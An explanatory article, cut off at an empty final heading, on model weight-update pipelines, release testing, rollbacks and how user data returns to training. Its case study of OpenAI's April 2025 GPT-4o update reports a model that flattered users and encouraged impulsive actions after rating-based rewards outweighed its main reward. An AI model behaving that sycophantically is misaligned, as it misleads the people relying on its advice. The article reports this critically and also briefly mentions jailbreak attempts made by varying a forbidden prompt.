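The rollout server decompresses the delta, adds up the distances to recover the positions of the changed weights, and overwrites those weights with the new values. It then calculates a checksum of the whole model and compares it with the trainer's.

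The delta holds the new weight values, not their differences from the old ones. When a difference is added to an old weight, the sum can round to the wrong number, especially for weights near zero, and the error would carry over into later versions. Overwriting the old weights involves no arithmetic, so the result is exact even after a long chain of deltas.

Sending 1% of the weights does not by itself make the file 100 times smaller, because the positions take up space too. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 1% is 70 million weights. Their new values take 140 MB, and four-byte positions add 280 MB, for a total of 420 MB. Hu and colleagues give the general formula for this simple encoding:

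full size / delta size = 1 / (3ρ)

Here ρ is the share of weights that changed. At 1%, the delta is 33 times smaller than the full 14 GB. Two-byte distances make it 50 times smaller, and compression shrinks it further. In PULSE's benchmarks, the finished deltas were on average 79 times smaller than the full model.

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models on maths problems for 400 steps each and measured the share of weights that stayed identical from one step to the next. The models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. On average, about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed identical, and about 98% did in the steps that changed the most weights.

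They then used PULSE over the public internet to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one on maths and one on programming. The deltas averaged 108 MB, 130 times smaller than the full model. Over a 400-megabit connection, a rollout server with the previous version could update in 3.9 seconds, while downloading the full model took 281 seconds. Every reconstruction passed its checksum, so the rollout servers had exactly the weights that a full copy would have given them. Hu and colleagues compared a similar method with full updates over 500 training steps, and the average reward was 0.738 with both.

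Hugging Face calls a change of less than 1% per step something the arithmetic guarantees. That is too strong, because the share depends on several choices in training:

- *Learning rate.* Larger steps change more weights. PULSE's deltas were smaller over the internet than in the benchmarks partly because the rate was 0.000001 instead of 0.000003. The initial training of a model uses rates 100 to 1,000 times higher, so its deltas would be much larger. In reinforcement learning, Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so the usable rates happen to be the ones that give small deltas.
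- *Optimiser.* The limit on step size applies to Adam. Plain gradient descent has no such limit, and the researchers did not test it or newer optimisers such as Muon.
- *Number format.* In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, the share of weights that changed was 99.5% in 32-bit form, 2.4% in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16), 0.6% in bf16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format.
- *Time between updates.* Changes add up, although more than 98% of the bf16 weights were still identical after eight steps.

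Even with bf16, Adam and a learning rate of 0.000001, Jiang and colleagues measured changes of about 2% per step in two Qwen3 models.

### Deltas through cloud storage

Small deltas make it practical to generate rollouts far from the training server. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this for a coding model with just over a trillion parameters. After every training step, each training process compares its part of the weights with its previous upload and sends only the difference to a shared storage bucket in Amazon's cloud. The processes upload in parallel and in the background, so training does not pause. Although training updates every weight, the compressed differences come to a few gigabytes.

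Rollout clusters in the United States and Europe download these deltas and rebuild the weights independently, without needing a direct connection to the training cluster. This separation also limits the effect of failures. The training job kept going through many partial or complete outages of the rollout service and the test environments.

Cursor does not publish its encoding or its transfer times. Hugging Face cites a related measurement by Fireworks AI, which ran Composer 2's rollout servers. For a 1,024 GiB model, the average delta was 20.3 GiB, or about 2% of the model's size.

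Hugging Face built an open version of the design for its training library TRL. Its bucket has one folder for anchors, which are full snapshots of the weights, and another for deltas. By default, every tenth update is an anchor. The training server sends the rollout server only a short message with the names of the bucket and the file. Several rollout servers can read the same file, and the training server does not need to keep track of how many there are.

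For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, each update shrank from 1.2 GB to between 20 and 35 MB, with a pause of about a second. Hugging Face also trained a model to play the word game Wordle with the training server, the rollout server and the game on three machines with no shared private network. These models are tiny compared with Composer 2, and Hugging Face had not yet measured the method on a training job spread over several machines. The software keeps an extra copy of the weights in ordinary memory on both the training server and the rollout server.

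Cloud storage removes the need for a direct connection between the trainer and the server. But a bucket with an anchor and its deltas contains everything needed to rebuild the model, so it needs as much protection as the training server's own disks.

### What later systems changed

Researchers at Nvidia and Aalto University built NeMo-DCR for models too large for a single machine. The training cluster and the rollout cluster divide these models differently. If one splits a matrix by rows and the other splits it by columns, the same weight has a different position on each cluster. NeMo-DCR identifies each change by its place in the standard checkpoint format, which both clusters can already read. The inference engine's loading code then puts the change in the right place.

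It also encodes most changes as XOR masks, which mark the bits that differ. If a weight changes from 0011111100000001 to 0011111100000010, the mask is 0000000000000011. Small changes produce masks that are mostly zeros, which compress well. In tests where 3% or 5% of the weights changed, using masks made the deltas 38% to 40% smaller than sending new values alone. Some weights need full new values. For example, a conversion step may multiply a group of weights by a shared factor before the rollout server loads them, and a mask made from the original weights would then flip the wrong bits.

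NeMo-DCR starts sending the first part of a delta while it is still computing the rest. It also changes the weights in place, so rollout servers don't need a second copy of the model. In tests with real training updates sent between two cloud regions, updating a 30-billion-parameter model took 5.2 seconds, compared with 103.6 with PULSE, and updating a 235-billion-parameter model took 28.5 seconds, compared with 793.4. Jiang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and PULSE's own tests had used models of no more than 7 billion parameters.

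Deltas can also help inside a data centre. *Delta Weight Sync*, from the open-source training library verl, describes a version that broadcasts the changes over the cluster's usual network. Each training GPU compares only its own part of the model, so it doesn't need to assemble complete matrices first.

| System | Model | Connection | Full weights | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 7 billion | Internet, 400 megabits/s | 281 s | 3.9 s |
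| verl | 7 billion | Inside a cluster | 9.1 s | 3.8 s |
| verl | 72 billion | Inside a cluster | 36.9 s | 12.0 s |
| SparseRL-Sync | 106 billion | Inside a cluster, no RDMA | 45.6 s | 2.3 s |
| NeMo-DCR | 120 billion | Between cloud regions | 750 s | 23–50 s |
| NeMo-DCR | 1 trillion | Between cloud regions | 87.5 min | 150–300 s |

NeMo-DCR's times in the table come from tests that changed 3% or 5% of the weights, which is more than the researchers saw in real training.

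Sending only the changes to the weights, called a delta, helps most on slow connections. verl sends only 1% to 3% of the data but is just two to three times as fast as a full broadcast, because the machines still have to find, collect and apply the changes. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, with 32 training GPUs, a full transfer becomes faster than building a delta once the connection between clusters exceeds about 200 gigabits a second. A company with a network that fast may be better off sending full copies, since it then doesn't have to keep a chain of deltas in order.

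### Missing deltas, wrong bases and mixed versions

A delta works correctly only when applied to the version it was made from. Suppose weight A changes in version 42 and weight B changes in version 43. If a server still on version 41 applies the delta for 43, it gets the new B but keeps the old A. The training server never produced that combination, yet the engine can run it without reporting an error. XOR masks can do more damage, because flipping bits in the wrong old value may produce a number far from the weight's value in either version.

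Version numbers prevent most of these mistakes. In Miahi and Belilovsky's protocol, a server applies a single delta only if the server is exactly one version behind. Otherwise, it downloads the latest anchor and applies every later delta in order. The training server marks a file as ready only after the upload is complete, so no server reads a partial file. If a delta upload fails, the training server uploads a full checkpoint instead.

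PULSE's training server makes an anchor every 50 versions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a new server may therefore have to download 49 deltas, about 5.3 GB in total, as well as the 14 GB anchor. More frequent anchors would reduce the number of deltas to download, but the training server would have to upload more.

*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu et al., 2026) proposes that a new server copy its weights from a running server that has the right version. The running server can act as a source only after it has successfully generated text with those weights. The researchers have not yet tested this end to end.

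A version number is useful only if the receiving software checks it. The simplified code in Hugging Face's post reads each delta's metadata but applies the delta without comparing its version with the one already loaded, though the full software may do more. The number can also be wrong; for example, vLLM has a function that changes the recorded version without changing any weights.

Checksums provide a separate test, and the errors they catch depend on what they cover. verl calculates a checksum for each batch of changes and checks it before applying them. This catches damage in transit, but an intact batch applied to the wrong base would pass. PULSE's checksum covers the whole model after the update, so it catches both errors. The checksum takes 0.8 of the 3.9 seconds. If it doesn't match, the server discards the weights and starts again from an anchor.

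Without a check of the whole model, a single corrupted weight could go unnoticed for a long time, because most deltas would not change it. Hugging Face's regular anchors replace every weight, so such an error lasts at most ten updates.

An update can also stop partway and leave the engine with a mixture of old and new weights. vLLM's documentation warns that the engine's health check still passes after a failed update, so an operator who relies on it could keep sending requests to a partly updated model. The training server has to repeat the entire update before the engine generates anything else.

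Jiang and colleagues' system blocks new requests until every rollout server has confirmed the update, and then records the new version. After a failure, the system can't tell which XOR masks a server has already applied, and applying one twice would restore the old value. The retry therefore sends complete new values for all the changed weights, which gives the right result whichever masks were applied. In a test of 50 training steps, the researchers shut down a rollout server mid-update every five steps. The average reward was 0.41, the same as with full broadcasts and no failures.

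All of these checks are designed to catch accidental errors. With checksums alone, someone who can write to the bucket can replace a delta, calculate the checksum of the altered model and publish both, and every server will accept them. PULSE's training server also signs its list of checksums with a secret key, which stops a storage provider from doing this but not an intruder who controls the training server. NeMo-DCR's protocol assumes that machines may crash but will not send false information.

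A rollout server can also falsely report that it is running the latest weights. In PULSE's internet test, anonymous volunteers generated the rollouts, so separate machines checked a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for each rollout.

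## How an updated model is tested, released to users and withdrawn

A rollout server can use new weights as soon as they arrive intact. Before a company releases them to the public, people have to decide whether the model is good and safe enough. Engineers also usually convert it to a format that takes less memory or computation to run, and add instructions and filters. Any of these changes can leave users with a different system from the one the company tested.

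### Choosing and testing a checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, and the developer has to choose one. Cursor tests checkpoints while training continues. Its system reserves some GPUs, copies a checkpoint to them and runs the model inside a fixed version of Cursor's real product, so the model has the same tools and instructions as in service. The main test uses tasks from Cursor's own engineers, partly because public benchmarks often leak into training data.

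OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one updated model. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it describes four kinds of check on the combined model:

- *Offline evaluations* run the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding, and also examine its personality.
- *Expert testers* talk to the model at length and judge whether its behaviour seems right.
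- *Safety evaluations* measure whether the model helps malicious users and how it handles subjects such as suicide. For the most capable models, they also cover cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- *A/B tests* give the new model to a small number of users and compare their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old one.

The tests don't always use the final weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026), the published report on their tests, covers several checkpoints. The company based its final risk judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Experts testing whether the model could help with biological weapons generally used an earlier checkpoint without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden the model's knowledge. This choice makes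 sense, but it assumes the earlier checkpoint was about as capable as the final one.

Other tests leave out part of the finished service. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran its main safety evaluations without the filters that protect the public version, because it wanted the model itself to behave safely. It also simulated more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

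Published scores can change too. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing the card because it had set up the test wrongly. It also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than those first released.

### Converting the model for service

A serving system runs faster and costs less if it stores numbers with fewer bits. Cursor uses a version of NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, for the experts in its Composer 2 model. Each number is stored as a plus or minus sign and one of eight sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6), and every block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor.

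Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.03. The scale is then 0.03 / 6 = 0.005, and a weight of 0.019 becomes 0.019 / 0.005 = 3.8. The nearest allowed size is 4, so the serving system uses 4 × 0.005 = 0.020. The block takes 72 bits, including its 8-bit scale, compared with 256 in bf16.

That rounding moves the weight by 0.001, about as far as 330 reinforcement learning steps of 0.000003 would move it if they all went in the same direction. The model usually still works because rounding errors go in different directions and partly cancel out. Still, testing the 16-bit checkpoint can't establish how the 4-bit version behaves.

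Cursor reduces this risk by using the 4-bit format during the forward pass of reinforcement learning, so the model learns with the rounding already present. Training failed with the original format because it also used one scale for a whole array of numbers, so the rounding for one token could depend on unrelated text in the same batch. Cursor gave each token its own scale instead.

Different chips also need different software. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, so the same weights run in several implementations that are supposed to give answers of equal quality.

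Finally, the company adds a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's message, and filters that can block a request or an answer. The company can use these to make two products from one set of weights. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable blocks more requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to approved users.

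A filter can also send a request to a different model. When Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, flagged certain requests to the earlier Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered them instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the tool recorded the switch in a separate log. Outside testers who didn't check that log could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

### Trial, full release and rollback

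Engineers often start with a canary release, in which they send a small share of requests to the new version and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. Companies can also stage a release by customer. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations first and planned to release it to paying ChatGPT users within days.

A small trial is good at finding common faults but can miss rare ones. If one answer in 1,000 is faulty, a trial of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Someone still has to notice the faulty answer and connect it to the update.

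After full release, the company watches error rates, user ratings and complaints. If it finds a serious problem, it can roll back by sending requests to the old version again. This requires the old weights, software and settings, and enough machines to run them.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update made the model agree with users too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The new version flattered people, supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

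The update combined several changes, including new ways to use memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from ratings gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 1.0. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.95 to 0.64. If each reward counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.75, and training makes flattery more likely even though neither reward has changed.

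OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that separates the effect of ratings from the effects of the other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

Before release, the new model generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the release tests measured it. The company decided to release the model based on the good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' concerns.

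The A/B test was a weak check because ratings had helped to train the model and also helped to judge it. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, that bias can favor a sycophantic model both in training and in the test.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem without replacing any weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

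OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to give expert testers' opinions more weight, invite volunteers to try some models early and announce even small updates.

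### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's problem began after training. As it explains in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), faults in its serving system made Claude's answers worse for some users:

| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
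| Wrong characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 2 September |
| Software lost likely tokens | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | 4–12 September |

In the first case, some ordinary requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. The share was small until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread requests across machines increased it. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

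Errors in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, a user who sends 44 requests has a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error.

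The third fault's history began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which could make two parts of the software rank different tokens as most likely. On 26 August 2025, they released a fix and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method of ranking tokens. For some batch sizes, that method gave completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

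Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users hadn't reported them. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase to that day's routine change. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

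Anthropic switched to an exact but slightly slower method of ranking tokens and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality checks on the live service. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand. Cryptographic proof that the right weights were loaded would not have caught these faults, because they lay in the software and settings around the weights.

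### Dated versions, aliases and hidden changes

Businesses often use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. Each request includes a model name. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to one version, while an alias can be switched by the provider to a newer version without the customer changing their software.

In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant. Developers could use the new version through the alias "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. That May, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API so that it gave fewer long or bullet-heavy answers, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Readers may prefer that style, but the change could break a program that expects a bulleted list.

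An app can also change while the model in the API stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, which controls how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium. On 26 March, a bug began deleting earlier reasoning in some sessions, so the model seemed forgetful. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep messages very short, and coding got worse. Anthropic reversed the changes on 7, 10 and 20 April.

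Claude Code had displayed a notice about the lower default, but some customers still accused the company of not being open enough about the change. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, rejected the criticism. At the time, users of some other Claude products could not change the setting.

The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal tests. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a small test. Suppose a model solves 70% of 500 tasks. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is

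√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points, so a drop of three points could easily be luck. It would take nearly 1,900 tasks per run to make that drop twice the standard error. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and removes lines one at a time to measure their effects.

A customer who needs stable behaviour should therefore use a dated version, but that covers only one kind of change:

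| Change | Does a dated version prevent it? | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to new weights | Yes | Use the dated name |
| The company edits an app's system prompt | No | Use the API with a fixed prompt |
| The default effort changes | No | Set the effort in every request |
| The company changes its filters | No | Record refusals and model switches |
| The serving software develops a fault | No | Repeat the same tests regularly |
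| The company retires the model | No | Test the replacement before the deadline |

Filters can change well after a release. Anthropic (2026) revised its system card for Fable 5 to explain that some concerns applied to an earlier version of the safeguards.

Models can be retired quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for its o3 model and 30 days for GPT-4.5, The Decoder reported. GPT-5.6 Sol began reaching ChatGPT users on 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a 23 November notice in which OpenAI announced plans to remove the model from ordinary chats on 23 December, about five and a half months after the rollout began.

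Users may also become attached to a particular model. The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model* notes that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 even though some users said its personality mattered to them emotionally.

Governments can force a withdrawal without notice. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control order, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Customers who can't accept this risk can run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines, but then they have to maintain and test the serving software themselves.

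### When a small update needs new safety tests

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises a full risk assessment for every update. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI (2026) says it will revise a model's risk report under European rules if something has seriously weakened the case for considering the model safe. Examples include new abilities from further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident. When OpenAI releases an updated model, it may run lighter tests to decide whether a full assessment is necessary.

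OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need revision. It can leave a report unchanged if the model's abilities have not changed much, the model is at least as safe as before, or a more capable model is due within a month. Its separate *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with dangerous abilities above a set level until safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

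Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that doesn't advance the frontier, it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

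A model update with a small change in version number can still be tested extensively. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran expert trials, automated tests and alignment checks, and published a card of about 200 pages. OpenAI covered two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, by adding an appendix to Astra's card.

These rules depend on how much a model has changed, which the company needs tests to judge. They also focus mainly on abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered a full reassessment, because it changed how the model treated people more than what it could do. OpenAI's framework covers harmful manipulation, but mainly influence campaigns and election interference, and it relies more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand. The company's 2025 promise to block releases over bad behaviour is therefore the more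 relevant protection against another such update.

### Fast updates or slower gates

Fast updates let a company learn from real use. OpenAI argues that its tests can't predict every change in tone or style, and user complaints helped expose the faults in both 2025 cases. A fast process also delivers repairs sooner. Anthropic first deployed its routing fix on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach the company's whole platform until 16 September or Amazon's until 18 September. Cursor, which can release a model every five hours, could in principle replace a bad one the same day.

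Small, frequent updates should also make faults easier to trace, but only if each update contains few changes. OpenAI put several changes into one update and afterwards could not say exactly how much each change had contributed to the fault.

The main objection is that users become the testers, including people who rely on a chatbot for personal advice. A short A/B test also mostly measures first impressions. OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A few more days of the same test might not have helped. Anthropic's prompt line passed weeks of testing because the early tests were too narrow. Slowing a release is most useful when the company uses the extra time to run different tests or to wait for effects that take time to appear.

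A gradual release and a quick rollback probably protect users from faults in style or quality better than a long delay does. They offer less protection against a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, because switching the model off doesn't undo an attack. Such a model can also cause harm before its public release. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI warned in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) about the risks of developing and testing models internally. It required its Astra model to pass alignment tests before internal use, restricted access at first and paused any work that did not meet the new security rules.

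## How users' conversations and ratings return to training

Users of a deployed model produce data that may help train the next one. They write prompts, correct wrong answers, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and keep or undo the code the model wrote. Only some of this data reaches a training server, depending on the account type, the user's settings and the company's filters.

### From a chat to a training example

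Suppose someone with a free ChatGPT account asks for help with a complaint about a broken washing machine. The message includes a name, a phone number and an order number. The model gets a point of consumer law wrong, so the user corrects it and presses thumbs-down.

The serving system stores the conversation so that the user can return to it and the company can look for abuse. Google, for example, also collects uploaded files, location, crash reports, data from connected apps and the steps the model took to reach an answer, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

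Before training on a conversation, the company has to check the account type, the training setting and whether the chat was temporary. If it checks when the chat arrives, it has to check again before the next training run starts, because the user may delete the chat or change the setting in between.

The company then tries to remove personal details. Before using conversations to improve its models, OpenAI separates them from user accounts (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes a similar step. This removes the link to the user's email address, but the washing-machine message still contains a name and a phone number.

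OpenAI built a small model, Privacy Filter, to find personal details in text. It released a public version in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026) and uses a customised version itself. The filter reads the whole text in one pass and marks eight kinds of private information, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. Software can then replace a phone number, for example, with a label such as "private phone". In OpenAI's example email about a product launch, the filter also masks the launch date, which a model might need to make sense of the message.

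On one benchmark, OpenAI found that the filter caught 98.04% of the personal details, and that 94.04% of what it marked was personal. At that rate, it would miss about 20,000 of every million personal details. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and does not make text anonymous. A rare job and the name of a small town may together identify someone, even if neither looks private alone.

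After discarding duplicates and spam, the company needs to know which answers were good. Google's human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were inaccurate, harmful or low-quality, and suggest better ones. OpenAI may send selected portions of chats to outside firms for labelling. A program can also look for indirect signs of an answer's quality, such as a user repeating the same question.

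The washing-machine chat could then enter training in several forms:

- *An example to imitate.* A reviewer writes a correct answer, and training makes its tokens more likely.
- *A comparison.* A reviewer marks the corrected answer as better than the original, and a separate reward model learns to score answers from many such choices.
- *A direct reward.* The thumbs-down becomes a low score, and training makes the original answer less likely.

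For comparisons, a common formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for responses A and B. If they are 2 and 0.5, the formula gives an 82% probability that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities match people's choices.

A thumbs-down is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the user may have objected to a legal error, the tone or the length. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages don't state what share of eligible conversations ends up in training, or in what form.

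### Consumer, business and API accounts

OpenAI trains its models on data from personal accounts by default. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on data from business customers or API developers unless they agree. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's notice explain the rules for consumers.

| Account | Does the company train on chats? | How long does it usually keep them? |
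|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until deletion, then up to 30 days |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | If the user allows it | Until deletion, then up to 30 days; training data up to 5 years |
| Gemini apps, personal | If "Keep Activity" is on | 18 months by default; up to 3 years after human review |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise | Not by default | Until deletion, or as the workspace's policy requires |
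| Claude for Work, Enterprise | Not by default | Until deletion, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Not by default | Up to 30 days for abuse logs; longer for some features |
| Anthropic API | Not by default | Up to 30 days; longer for some features |

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether their conversations could be used for training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up. Anthropic calls this giving permission, but Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allowed training unless the user disabled it. Under that default, people who click through the screen without reading it allow training.

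When a user opts out, Anthropic stops using both old and new chats in future training runs, while OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The main ChatGPT switch doesn't cover voice recordings or the wider project files that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, can read. Each has its own control.

A user who wants to keep one conversation out of training can use a temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini, or an incognito chat in Claude. The company still stores the chat for a while. OpenAI may keep it for 30 days, and Google keeps it for 72 hours.

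Businesses can choose to share their data, and OpenAI gives some of them free tokens in return. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes a daily allowance for eligible organisations of up to 1 million tokens on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. The organisation must confirm that it has permission to share the data, so a shop that runs its customer-service bot on the API could agree on behalf of customers who have never seen OpenAI's settings. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a similar opt-in scheme for coding sessions. Developers who use Google's API without paying have less protection. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow human reviewers to read their prompts and the answers, and allow Google to use both to improve its products.

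### Ratings and safety reviews

Rating an answer can override an opt-out. If a ChatGPT user who has turned off training presses thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. In the washing-machine case, that would include the first message with the name and phone number. When someone rates an answer, Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years. This also applies to business accounts, according to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, but owners of team and enterprise accounts can disable the rating buttons. If a Gemini user has Keep Activity off, a feedback report includes the last 24 hours of chats.

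Safety reviews are another exception. Anthropic may train models that detect misuse on conversations its systems flag. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep the text of flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even if the user has opted out. Google uses human reviewers to protect its service even when Keep Activity is off.

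Some businesses negotiate zero data retention, under which the AI provider normally stores no prompts or answers after processing them. But OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse, and it may withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers.

Anthropic restricted zero retention for its most capable models in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It now normally keeps their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default, no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each access. *Covered Models* extends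 the rule to later versions but temporarily exempts eligible customers for Fable while Anthropic introduces a system that lets them store the monitoring data themselves.

Permission to keep data and permission to train on it are separate. In OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times, a court ordered the company to preserve user data. OpenAI said the order did not change which chats it used for training.

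### Why deleting a chat leaves the model unchanged

Deleting a chat removes a record from storage. It does not reverse the changes that training on the chat made to the weights.

Deleting a chat does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. For example, suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each training example. A chat with the value 10 moves the weight to 1, and a second chat with the value 0 moves it back to 0.9. If the user then deletes the first chat, the weight is still 0.9, although it would have stayed at 0 if the company had never used that chat. Subtracting the chat's original effect of 1 gives −0.1, which is also wrong, because the second update started from a weight that the first had already changed.

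A real model has billions of weights, and each update combines many conversations. The surest way to remove a deleted chat's influence is to return to a checkpoint from before the chat entered training and repeat the later training without it. Doing this for every deletion request would be extremely expensive. Anthropic therefore promises to leave deleted chats out of future training, but says they remain in training runs already in progress and in finished models.

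Removing names and account details from a chat can make it harder to delete later, because the company may no longer be able to find the user's chat. OpenAI normally deletes a chat from its systems within 30 days, but according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, it makes an exception for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Once people have reviewed a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

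Models can repeat passages from their training data, although they don't store conversations as files and one chat among billions of tokens usually has very little effect. OpenAI gives its models extra training to reduce this repetition. Removing a password or phone number before training is much safer than relying on the finished model not to repeat it.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

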